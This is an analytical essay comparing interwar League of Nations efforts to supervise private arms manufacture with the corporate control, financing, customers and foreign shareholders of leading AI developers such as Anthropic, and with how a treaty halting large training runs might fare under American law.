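In September 1921 a subcommittee of the Temporary Mixed Commission, a League advisory body, listed six objections to uncontrolled private manufacture. They were that arms firms had:

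- stirred up war scares and persuaded their own countries to adopt warlike policies and buy more arms;
- tried to bribe officials at home and abroad;
- spread false reports about other countries' military and naval programmes to encourage spending;
- tried to sway public opinion by controlling newspapers;
- formed international rings that sped up the arms race by playing countries off against each other;
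- formed international trusts that raised the prices governments paid.

The commission also listed arguments for keeping private manufacture, and it decided that it could recommend neither abolition nor any particular form of control. Many people have nonetheless taken its list of objections for a verdict. John Simon, the foreign secretary, corrected this mistake in the Commons in April 1934. According to Hansard, he blamed a popular pamphlet, *The Secret International*, for printing the objections as six conclusions and leaving out the arguments on the other side. A British minister had already made the same correction in 1926. A government statement of May 1937, included in the League of Nations' *National Supervision of the Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* (1938), added that the subcommittee had never heard evidence on the accusations.

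Governments made the mistake too. In a paper included in the League of Nations' *Progress Report to the General Commission* (1933), Denmark, France, Poland and Spain quoted five of the objections as examples of the harm that arms firms did. *Brothers in Arms?*, an article on the arms-trade history website Arming All Sides, still repeats the mistake by saying the commission "concluded" that firms had stirred up war scares.

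The accusations could still have been true. But campaigners against private manufacture had no official finding to rely on, and British ministers were able to dismiss the campaigners' best-known piece of evidence.

### The drafts of the 1920s

The League first tried to control the trade in arms. A convention signed at Saint-Germain in 1919 had failed because Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States had not ratified it. By 1924 the Temporary Mixed Commission had drafted a new one requiring governments to license exports of war material and allow sales only to other governments.

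The United States was not a League member but sent a diplomat, Hugh Gibson, to the discussions. In *The Acting Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Gibson)*, the U.S. State Department instructed him not to take an active part in drafting. The department could not say whether the Senate would approve such a convention or whether Congress would pass laws to carry it out. It also refused any supervision by the League, and it disliked a clause that could have kept American arms from colonial peoples fighting for independence.

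Governments signed a convention on the arms trade in Geneva on 17 June 1925. It would have required export licences and regular published figures on the trade, but it never came into force. Countries that imported their arms had good reason to dislike it, because the figures would have shown their neighbours what they bought but not what other countries made for themselves in their own factories.

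To meet that complaint, the League also needed rules on manufacture. In 1924 the Temporary Mixed Commission had set aside prohibition and proposed that each government control its own private makers under common principles. According to the India Office file, the aims were to stop unauthorised manufacture and to prevent corruption in arms purchases. The League put off drafting a convention on manufacture until after the trade conference. The Council then appointed a special commission in December 1926, which first met in March and April 1927. In August 1928 its members failed to agree on a single text.

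The League produced a draft in 1929 on supervising private manufacture and publishing output figures. The hardest question was whether government arsenals should publish figures as well. The French navy built many of its ships in its own arsenals, while Britain and the United States relied more on companies. If only companies had to report, countries that depended on them would reveal more than others. In March 1930 Britain's foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, told the Commons that it would be difficult to accept the draft before governments agreed on general disarmament, according to Hansard.

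A French delegate named Aubert later explained why both texts failed. In the minutes attached to the League of Nations' *Note by the President of the Conference* (1934), he said that they had done nothing about the inequality between countries that produced arms and countries that did not, or the inequality between private and government factories.

### What governments could already control

The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, and one of its committees took over the work on arms makers. It asked governments what permission a company needed before it could manufacture arms. Forty had answered by June 1933, and the League of Nations printed their replies. They varied enormously:

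| Country | What a private arms maker needed |
| --- | --- |
| United States | No federal permit |
| Norway | No permit |
| France | A declaration to the local prefect for French service weapons and nothing for other weapons; the state had a monopoly on gunpowder and most high explosives |
| Britain | Permits under the laws on explosives, firearms and the naval treaties |
| Japan | Official authorisation for firearms, gunpowder and naval vessels |
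| Portugal | Not allowed; the state had a monopoly |

Japan's answer helps establish how the naval powers regulated their private yards. It cites a 1924 law, passed to carry out the naval limitation treaty, that required anyone building or repairing a naval vessel to get official authorisation. Japan therefore had something close to the British licence, even though Lord Lee had told Parliament in 1922 that Japan needed no legislation. The American answer suggests that Congress never passed an equivalent. France listed no licence for warships either.

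### The proposals to abolish private manufacture

Denmark, France, Poland and Spain proposed that every country abolish the private manufacture of arms, although France hardly licensed the industry at home. The factories could stay open under state ownership. Governments would take over only the stage of production at which an article no longer had any use except in war, so a steelworks could remain private but a gun factory could not.

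Turkey went further and proposed placing all arms factories, including state ones, under international ownership and management. Each factory would make only certain weapons, so that no country could equip an army from its own territory. This was the only proposal that would have taken control of arms production from governments as well as companies. The committee never discussed it in substance.

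Belgium, Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States opposed abolition. In a Lords debate in December 1932, a critic of the government complained that the British delegate had begun by disputing the committee's right to consider abolition at all. The League's lawyers rejected that argument. On 22 February 1933 the committee voted by a majority to refer both proposals to the conference's General Commission. Anthony Eden told the Commons in November 1934 that the commission, which had last met in June, had not yet considered the question.

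One of the opponents' serious arguments was that countries without arms industries would have to build factories or stockpile weapons in case of war. Supporters answered that arms already left a country only with its government's consent, so importers depended on foreign governments anyway. That was not true everywhere, since the United States did not generally require licences for arms exports until 1935.

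Under a Hague convention of 1907, a neutral government could not supply arms to a country at war, but its private companies could. If states owned every arms factory, a small country under attack might find that no neutral could legally sell it ammunition. France and its allies replied that the Covenant had changed the law and that neutral governments should no longer treat an aggressor and its victim alike. But a small country would still have had to trust the League to identify the aggressor quickly and the neutrals to take its side.

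Opponents also valued private firms because they could make civilian goods in peacetime and arms in an emergency. The four governments that wanted abolition saw this flexibility as a danger, because it let industrial countries prepare for war in peacetime and made secret production harder to detect. Both sides were probably right about the facts. On the eve of the First World War, French state arsenals employed 38,000 workers, while private arms factories employed 12,500. By 1918, about 80 per cent of France's 1.675 million armament workers were in private plants. Governments that expected another war of that size would be reluctant to give up this reserve.

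Public ownership might also have made it harder to cut production. The opponents argued that a government has obligations to its own workers, while a private firm that loses an arms order can often move its workers to other products. The abolitionists answered that workers' representatives were not the ones resisting cuts, but they offered no evidence. In the case of the British battlecruisers, however, members of Parliament had also worried about jobs in private yards, so a government could face this pressure whoever owned the factory.

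The abolitionists had a stronger point about embargoes. A government that wanted to stop arms reaching a war had to resist its own manufacturers, who would say that foreign competitors would take the orders. The Spectator (1934) made the same argument during the war between Bolivia and Paraguay. But the problem came partly from competition between countries, and state factories could have competed for the same customers.

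### The American draft of 1934

The United States then revived the talks by offering to help work out a system of control. In June 1934 its delegation circulated a memorandum, and on 2 July the committee adopted draft articles based on it. The articles postponed any decision on abolition and treated state and private factories alike.

Article A would make each government fully responsible for arms manufacture and trade in its territory. Article C would have governments promise not to make arms, or allow others to make them, above agreed quantities. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues contains the same two obligations. The American draft would require every private arms maker to have a licence and to tell its government about each order.

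Under the draft, governments would send copies of licences, lists of orders and yearly production figures to a permanent commission in Geneva, which would publish them. The commission would also arrange regular inspections, but these could not cover trade secrets or company finances. Export licences would have to reach Geneva some days before the goods left, so that other countries would learn of a shipment in advance. Because these duties also applied to state arsenals, the draft removed the main unfairness of the 1929 text. The Persian delegate, whose country imported its arms, welcomed the equal treatment of producers and importers.

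Aubert pointed out that some weapons would be much easier to supervise than others. Supervising warships might require only occasional inspections and a record of when work began and ended, the tonnage and the size of the guns. Aircraft, explosives and chemicals had civilian uses, so inspectors would have to spend more time inside factories. He also wanted them to see warehouse records, which could reveal material that a company had not declared. Advanced AI chips, like chemicals, have civilian uses that make them harder to supervise.

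Several important governments withheld full support from the draft. Japan said its position had not changed and its delegate would only forward the results to Tokyo. Britain praised the draft but reserved its decision. Switzerland worried that publishing orders would help commercial spies. Germany had left the conference in October 1933, when it was already evading its existing limits through foreign firms. Neither Germany nor Italy was on the committee that adopted the articles.

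The United States submitted a fuller version in November 1934, and the committee approved a text in April 1935. The British government accepted the text's principles but wanted to change the methods. By 1937 Britain doubted the value of "pressing forward with any isolated aspect of the armaments problem", according to the statement printed by the League of Nations. It would accept a convention on publishing defence budgets if the main powers did, and wanted to see progress on that before returning to arms makers.

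The draft also lacked its most important numbers. Article C referred to limits in an annex, but the conference had not agreed on how many guns, tanks or aircraft each country could have. Inspectors could have counted what a factory produced but not judged whether it was too much. The naval powers, by contrast, had agreed on ships and tonnages first, in 1922, and Britain and Japan then passed laws to make private yards respect them. Better rules for companies are unlikely to have saved the Disarmament Conference when governments could not agree on what they themselves would give up.

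### The retreat to national laws

On 30 September 1937 the League's Assembly asked members to consider supervising arms makers through their own laws, if they had not already done so. The League printed replies from 19 governments, few of which promised anything new. Ecuador had no arms factories. Canada had just introduced export permits but saw little point in registering manufacturers when it had hardly any. Hungary refused to take a position until it had equal rights to arm.

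The most striking reply came from the United States. In 1924 the State Department had not known whether Congress would pass a law to carry out an arms convention, but now it reported that existing American law would let the country comply with practically all of the 1925 convention and the 1935 draft. Manufacturers and traders had to register with the secretary of state, usually for a fee of $500, and keep records that officials could inspect. To help enforce the law, Congress barred federal agencies from buying arms from companies that had failed to register.

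The United States had acquired much of the domestic power it would have needed to carry out a treaty, but there was no treaty. Registration also did not limit production, so a registered company could legally make as many guns as it could sell.

### The Nye Committee

A Senate investigation led by Gerald Nye of North Dakota prompted much of the American interest in arms makers. According to the Boston Public Library, the committee questioned nearly two hundred witnesses between September 1934 and February 1936 and issued seven reports. Its members agreed on many of the industry's faults but split four to three over public ownership, the subject of the U.S. Senate's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936).

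Senators Nye, Clark, Bone and Pope wanted the government to own enough facilities to build all its warships and to make gun forgings, shells and armour plate. Senators George, Vandenberg and Barbour preferred strict control of private firms, which they thought would be better for peace, defence and the economy in all but a few isolated cases.

The U.S. Senate's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) found that almost no American munitions company made only military goods, which made wider nationalisation difficult. Westinghouse, General Electric and General Motors were among the largest suppliers to the armed forces, but they mostly made civilian goods. The committee's majority therefore focused on nationalising the manufacture of products with little or no civilian market.

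Congress did not adopt the majority's plan. The plan would have added little to the power the US Navy already had over warships as their buyer. It might have reduced lobbying by shipbuilders, and would have removed the yards that the Soviet Union was about to approach for a battleship.

### The British Royal Commission

The Nye hearings implicated British firms and increased pressure for an inquiry in London. The government announced a Royal Commission in February 1935. Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* reports that more than fifty organisations, representing over two million people, made submissions in favour of banning the private trade. Unlike the American senators, the commissioners could not compel anyone to give evidence.

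Several witnesses had run Britain's wartime arms production. Lloyd George now called for nationalisation without waiting for other powers. Christopher Addison, a former minister of munitions, said that private manufacture had failed dangerously in the first nine months of the First World War. According to the press report *Arms Inquiry*, he told the commission that only the state arsenal at Woolwich had delivered supplies as promised up to May 1915.

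Maurice Hankey, the cabinet secretary, took the opposite view. According to another newspaper report, *Arms Commission*, he said he had "a terror" of abolishing private industry because it would mean disaster for imperial defence. The chairman of Imperial Chemical Industries was less helpful to the firms. Asked about sales to both Japan and China, he said he had no objection to selling to both sides.

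The commissioners reported in 1936 and unanimously rejected a state monopoly. Their main reason was that a private firm could keep its machines and skilled workers busy on other products until war came, while the state would have to maintain idle factories whose equipment would go out of date. Addison's evidence that private firms could not expand fast enough on their own does not really refute this argument, because the commissioners agreed that the government had to plan with industry in advance.

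They also considered a state monopoly in every country at once. They thought it would probably neither reduce the supply of arms nor make peace more likely, because governments would still want to profit from sales abroad, with the money going to taxpayers instead of shareholders.

The commission said the old charges against British firms were few and the evidence scanty. It was not persuaded that the firms had stirred up war scares, and it did not believe that they had tried to bribe British officials. But it had not looked for evidence of bribery abroad, which was one of the main complaints. J. A. Spender, one of the commissioners, later wrote that he took the scandals more seriously after hearing the companies defend themselves.

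The commission did want much more public control. It recommended a minister with power over arms production and foreign orders, limits on profits, and state factories able to make some weapons of every type. Officials at the time asked only whether there was some objection to an arms export, and the commission wanted them to ask whether each export was desirable.

Hankey wrote the government's response, according to Arming All Sides. Published in May 1937, it accepted the case against nationalisation and rejected most of the new controls. The government said that Britain kept a small army in peacetime but might suddenly need a large one, and that export orders helped to keep the necessary factories in use. It argued that stricter licensing would send those orders to foreign competitors. The government thus admitted that it valued private arms makers partly because they could expand quickly,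 which made it less willing to limit them by treaty. Britain did not create a Ministry of Supply until 1939.

### French nationalisation

France acted without waiting for an international agreement. A law of 11 August 1936 gave the government until 31 March 1937 to expropriate all or part of any company that made or sold war material. Owners received the value of what they lost but no profit. If they rejected the government's offer, arbitrators set the amount. Every company left in private hands needed a licence of up to five years, which the state could cancel if the company broke the law.

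Ministers used these powers selectively. According to the French note printed by the League of Nations, the war and navy departments took over 12 factories, groups of factories or workshops, including some that belonged to Schneider, Renault and Hotchkiss, and military engineers became their managers. The air ministry expropriated 17 businesses, but it had no staff to run them. It put the assets into six "national companies", in which the state held most of the shares and the existing technical staff stayed on.

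The government presented the law as a contribution to peace. It said that national control was the first condition for any international control of arms, and that France's example would encourage other countries. The argument has some merit, because after 1936 French officials knew far more about the industry and could order much of it to stop. If the Disarmament Conference had produced a treaty, France would have been well placed to comply with it.

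In practice, though, state ownership served rearmament. In September 1936, a month after the law passed, the government approved a four-year army programme worth 14 billion francs. It wrote in its own note that holding shares in arms companies would help it prepare industry for mobilisation. However, aircraft production stayed low until 1938 and rose sharply only in 1939.

The French state also took up the export business that campaigners had hoped to end. The national aircraft companies had a joint office for foreign sales, and the war department planned sales organisations abroad. The British commissioners had predicted that state arms makers would do much the same. Ministers also did not think they had to own a yard to get warships from it. They still had the power to expropriate when they let a private yard in Saint-Nazaire begin the battleship *Jean Bart*.

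## Who controls, funds and buys from the leading AI developers?

No government is the most important customer of the leading American AI developers, as the French state already was for the arms factories it took over in 1936. Founders control most of these developers, investors and suppliers provide much of the capital, and businesses and consumers buy most of what they sell. Chinese developers also have many private customers, but the state has much more power over these companies.

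Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers the clearest view of such a company because American law required it to disclose its finances and ownership before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and an amended version, the *S-1/A-1*, which added third-quarter figures, on 2 November. The shares began trading on 19 November, after what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called the largest initial public offering in history.

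### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and a vote on who runs it. The claim on profits is economic ownership, while the votes bring control. Most companies hand out the two together, but Anthropic has separated them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
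| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F (a single share) | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Investors, including the public | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Generally none | Yes |

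The trust is meant to be an independent group with no financial interest in the company and some expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. It chooses most of the board. Shareholders elect the remaining directors, and the founders hold a large enough share to decide those elections even if every other shareholder objects.

The founders may also be able to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that they can, and that they will largely run the company indefinitely. On this reading, the trust would take charge only once enough founders had left. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Dario Amodei, a founder and the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under proxies that the charities cannot revoke, and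 employees who join a competitor lose their voting stock.

Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, but their shares generally carry no votes, so neither company could use them to replace a director or halt a training run. A preliminary filing in November projected Amazon's stake at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*. Anthropic then sold more shares than it had assumed in the filing, so the actual stakes are probably a fraction of a percentage point smaller. Each was worth more than $100 billion at the IPO price, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

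Public investors paid $93.5 billion for voting shares (Anthropic, 2026), but they cannot win a general vote against the founders. A government that had bought all of those shares could not have done so either, which is a problem for proposals that Washington take ordinary stakes in AI companies.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's main company has the same legal form, and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can also remove that company's directors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) considers Anthropic's legal form more significant than the foundation, but these facts make that doubtful. A duty to balance several interests allows directors to slow down at some cost to profits but does not require them to, and no foreign government could rely on it.

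### Where the money comes from

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). In 2026 the company took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. The company's amended IPO filing added $17.0 billion for the third, bringing the nine-month total to $33.2 billion.

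Anthropic's sales roughly cover its operating costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on computing power it had rented at short notice and on a $2 billion charge for matching donations. The net loss for the nine months was much larger, at $104 billion, but it was mostly an accounting adjustment. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it would owe to investors who had lent it money on convertible terms, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss.

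By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts its available funds at $146.6 billion at the end of September, including a credit line. The share sale then raised about $91.6 billion before fees, and a group of technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares.

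Those companies included Google, Microsoft and the chip firms Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC, all of which stand to gain from the computing power that Anthropic buys. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee for leased Broadcom hardware, and Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of it in notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. A supplier with terms like these may have more practical influence over Anthropic than a shareholder with a few per cent of the votes.

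Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, according to its amended filing. Nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure over about two decades, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud business. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of the total is due within 12 months. At the third-quarter rate, a full year of sales would total about $68 billion, so the company needs to keep growing or draw on its savings to pay its suppliers.

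This could make restraint harder to accept. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, notes that some of the contracts require payment for years even if Anthropic does not use the capacity, and that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements. If a treaty capped training runs, Anthropic could use the spare chips to serve customers, but if there were too little demand, it would have a strong financial reason to fight the cap. Shipbuilders also lost work in 1922, but they could bill the Admiralty or Navy Department for cancelled ships, whereas no government is a party to most of these computing contracts.

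### Who buys from Anthropic

Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biggest customers are companies. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers paid it at least $100,000 each, more than 1,900 paid at least $1 million and about 250 paid at least $10 million. Many of them can leave quickly, because about 80 per cent of sales in the first half of the year came from usage-based charges, often without a long-term commitment.

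Many customers buy Claude through cloud marketplaces, which accounted for about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon, Google or Microsoft bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's prospectus, these three firms "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". If all three stopped selling Claude and supplying computing power, they could harm Anthropic more than any government could by cancelling its own subscriptions.

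The company earned about a third of its 2025 revenue, or roughly $1.5 billion, outside the United States, according to Eastmoney (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese financial news site. Foreign buyers give it another market that the US government does not control through its own budget.

### The other American developers

The other four leading American developers vary more in their sources of money than in their control:

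| Developer | Who controls the votes | Main sources of money | Main customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation, which appoints the board | Private investors and sales | Consumers and businesses |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes of its parent, Alphabet | Profits, mostly from advertising | Advertisers, consumers and cloud customers |
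| SpaceX's AI division | Elon Musk | Share sales, satellite internet and rocket launches | Consumers, businesses and governments |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | Profits from advertising | Advertisers |

OpenAI's finances are the most similar to Anthropic's. It raised $122 billion in a round that closed in March 2026, mostly from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. It has filed confidentially for a share sale of its own, which it expects in 2027. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the new company and OpenAI's foundation received about 26 per cent, but the foundation kept the right to appoint the directors.

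Google and Meta could pay for AI research without selling any AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, nearly three quarters of it from advertising, and Meta earned almost all its revenue from advertising. Both companies include AI models in free products. A government that refused to buy Google's models would barely reduce the advertising income that pays for them.

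SpaceX is an exception because the American government is one of its most important customers. SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and raised $85.7 billion on the stock market in June. NASA and the Pentagon pay it to launch astronauts and satellites, so Washington could threaten the rocket business to influence the AI division. Carrying out that threat would be awkward, because both agencies would struggle to replace those launches. Anthropic is also a large private customer of SpaceX. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to use one of SpaceX's data centres in Memphis, though either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice.

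### What the Chinese state controls

Private owners also started the best-known Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and paid for its early research with profits from High-Flyer, his hedge fund. Chinese company records showed that he held about 84 per cent of DeepSeek in early 2025. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, raised money from private investors. One of them, Alibaba, disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36 per cent of Moonshot. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, and a partnership of its senior managers nominates most of its directors.

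It is unclear how large a stake state funds held in DeepSeek or Moonshot by late 2026. State money is easier to find at Zhipu, another developer, where funds belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in March 2025.

The Chinese state can influence a company while owning very little of it. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Like Anthropic's founders, the state gained much more control than its economic stake alone would give it.

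The Chinese government also has powers over AI developers that don't depend on owning shares. Since August 2023, developers whose public chatbots could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. Company law also requires firms to provide for Communist Party organisations, though these have much more influence in some companies than in others. Officials can also give informal instructions. In early 2025, according to press reports, they told leading AI executives to avoid travelling to the United States.

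Beijing therefore probably doesn't need to own a Chinese company or buy from it to stop it from training a model. Foreign governments might still doubt that the training had stopped, much as the Allies had trouble proving who was paying for German submarine design work in The Hague. An order to stop also wouldn't undo the release of model weights a company had already published, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done.

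### If a government stopped buying

It is unclear what share of Anthropic's revenue comes from governments, but the known contracts are small relative to its total revenue. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $200 million of revenue in slightly more than a day.

In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended to keep defence contractors from using Claude in their military work. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* called the resulting legal battle the most prominent risk the company would have to disclose to investors.

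Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter. Losing favour with the world's largest government customer did not stop the company from selling or raising money. The ban may still have slowed its sales growth, and the effect of a full ban is unknown because a court soon suspended part of it.

Governments worldwide probably accounted for less than a tenth of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter. Even if they had made up a full tenth and all of them had stopped buying, the company would still have taken in about $15.3 billion, a third more than in the previous quarter. Losing every customer outside the United States would have cut revenue to about $11.3 billion, close to the previous quarter's level, if those customers made up the same share of sales as in 2025.

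The supply-chain label may have been more serious than the lost contracts because it could affect what other companies bought. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned investors about this kind of damage. A government that wants to restrain a developer can do more by discouraging its private customers than by cancelling its own orders, but to do so it needs legal authority over those customers or some other way to pressure them.

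Unlike the yard that was building the *Iowa* in 1922, an AI developer that lost its government orders would have other buyers for the same product. Anthropic might not need new customers, because it has at times wanted more computing power than cloud companies would supply. It could use the capacity the government gave up to serve its existing customers. Its available funds at the end of September were about twice the computing bills due over the following year, which could help it through a temporary fall in sales.

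## Can foreign shareholders limit what a government promises?

Foreign governments are among the investors who could keep an American AI developer in business without government contracts. State funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Oman have invested in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, and SoftBank, a private Japanese company, owns about 13 per cent of OpenAI. If the US government agreed to halt large training runs, these shares would probably fall in value, and their owners might try to block the halt or demand compensation.

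### The known holdings

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money, rarely publish the size of their stakes. These are the main foreign purchases on record:

| Investor | Developer | Purchases | Votes and board seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Co-led $30 billion round, February 2026; joined $65 billion round, May 2026; bought more in the November share sale | Share class unpublished; no known seat |
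| MGX | OpenAI | Co-led $122 billion round, March 2026 | No known seat; the foundation appoints the board |
| MGX | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Joined $20 billion round, January 2026 | No known seat; Musk controls the votes |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Joined rounds of September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 | Share class unpublished; no known seat |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Joined September 2025 round; led February 2026 round; co-led May 2026 round | Share class unpublished; no known seat |
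| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | Joined May 2026 round | Share class unpublished; no known seat |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | $3 billion, early 2026 | No known seat; Musk controls the votes |
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI | $64.6 billion in total by October 2026 | No known seat; the foundation appoints the board |

Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, reported the Qatari fund's purchases, and GIC (2026) named the members of the May round. The Qatari and Omani funds also invested in xAI, according to 东方财富网's *地缘政治重塑投资版图 主权财富基金加码AI并转向国家战略* (2026), a report on a study by IE University in Spain. SoftBank made its last three payments to OpenAI, $10 billion each, in April, July and October 2026, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

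*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake when the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a block of 846.8 million shares as about 5 per cent of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all. On those figures, MGX owns at least 1.2 per cent of Anthropic, and probably more, because the gain excludes what MGX paid for its shares.

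Private investors often negotiate a right to regular financial reports, but the funds have not published their terms. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, every shareholder gets the same financial reports. Delaware law also lets shareholders inspect some company records for a proper purpose, but that right is unlikely to cover model weights or training plans.

### What an unhappy shareholder could do inside the company

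Suppose the United States joins a treaty to halt large training runs for two years, and Congress passes a law to carry it out. A Gulf fund that owns 2 per cent of Anthropic but has no voting rights objects. At the closing price of 20 November, its stake would be worth about $30 billion. If the halt cut the share price by 30 per cent, the fund would lose about $9 billion.

The fund could not vote against the directors who complied. Voting shares would barely help, since a 2 per cent stake in the company would carry only about 1.5 per cent of the general vote. Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this vote fills only three of the seven board seats, and that the founders can decide all three. According to Lichtenberg, if the founders cannot agree, the votes of their special share are split in the same proportion as those of public shareholders. A small holder therefore still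 could not decide the result.

Investors can also influence a company that wants more money from them. In a memo that leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the hope of future investment could give Gulf states some soft power over the company. That danger is probably smaller now, because the November share sales left Anthropic with enough money to do without any single fund. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public and may have more reason to keep its private backers happy.

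*Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) criticises Anthropic for arguing that democracies must lead in AI without mentioning that Abu Dhabi owns part of the company. The omission is awkward, but it isn't evidence that Abu Dhabi has changed Anthropic's policy. If a fund did persuade the directors to oppose the halt, it could add to the lobbying against the halt, but it could not exempt the company from the law.

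### How CFIUS limits investors' rights beforehand

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. A 2018 law extended its reviews beyond takeovers to include some minority stakes. CFIUS can review a minority stake in a company with sensitive technology or large amounts of personal data if the stake gives the investor a board or observer seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology or data. Purely financial stakes usually fall outside its review.

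This gives investors a reason to accept weaker rights. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that helped found MGX, agreed to buy shares in the American chip company Cerebras, and the two firms then changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares. CFIUS cleared the deal in March 2025. The committee can also attach conditions to a purchase, such as limits on access to research, or require an investor to sell. According to press reports in 2023, the committee made a fund belonging to Saudi Arabia's state oil company sell its shares in Rain, an AI chip start-up.

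A government that expected to sign an AI treaty could use these reviews to keep foreign states off developers' boards and away from their research. It might even ask an investor to give up any future claim for compensation over safety rules. But a small stake without special rights, like our imaginary fund's, may never come up for review, so the committee could not set that condition.

### A claim in the American courts

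The takings clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Foreign owners can rely on it too. In 1917 the government requisitioned two ships that an American yard was building for a Russian company. The Supreme Court held in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931) that the company could sue for compensation, even though the United States did not recognise the Soviet government.

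The Gulf fund would have a much weaker case. It would have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears foreigners only if their own country lets Americans bring similar claims against that country. The fund would also need to show that it was itself injured, but the halt would apply to Anthropic. In *Starr International v. United States* (2017), a shareholder in the insurer AIG challenged the terms on which the government had acquired almost 80 per cent of the company. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge because the claim belonged to AIG. The shipbuilders who lost orders in 1922 did not have this problem because they had their own contracts with the government.

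Anthropic itself could sue, but it would probably lose. When a law restricts property without seizing it, American courts usually apply a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They weigh the economic damage, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. In 2002 the Supreme Court applied this approach to a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe, and held that the ban was not automatically a taking even though some landowners could build nothing. The AI halt would be eight months shorter, and Anthropic could keep selling its existing models. Its prospectus also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg notes, so they could hardly argue that a safety law was unforeseeable.

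The company's best argument would be that a temporary halt could do permanent damage. If its sales fell, it might default on its computing contracts before the two years were over.

Even a successful takings claim would normally bring only money. The Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts should not block a taking as long as the owner can get compensation afterwards. A judge could still suspend a halt if officials had imposed it without authority from Congress, but any American developer could raise that objection too.

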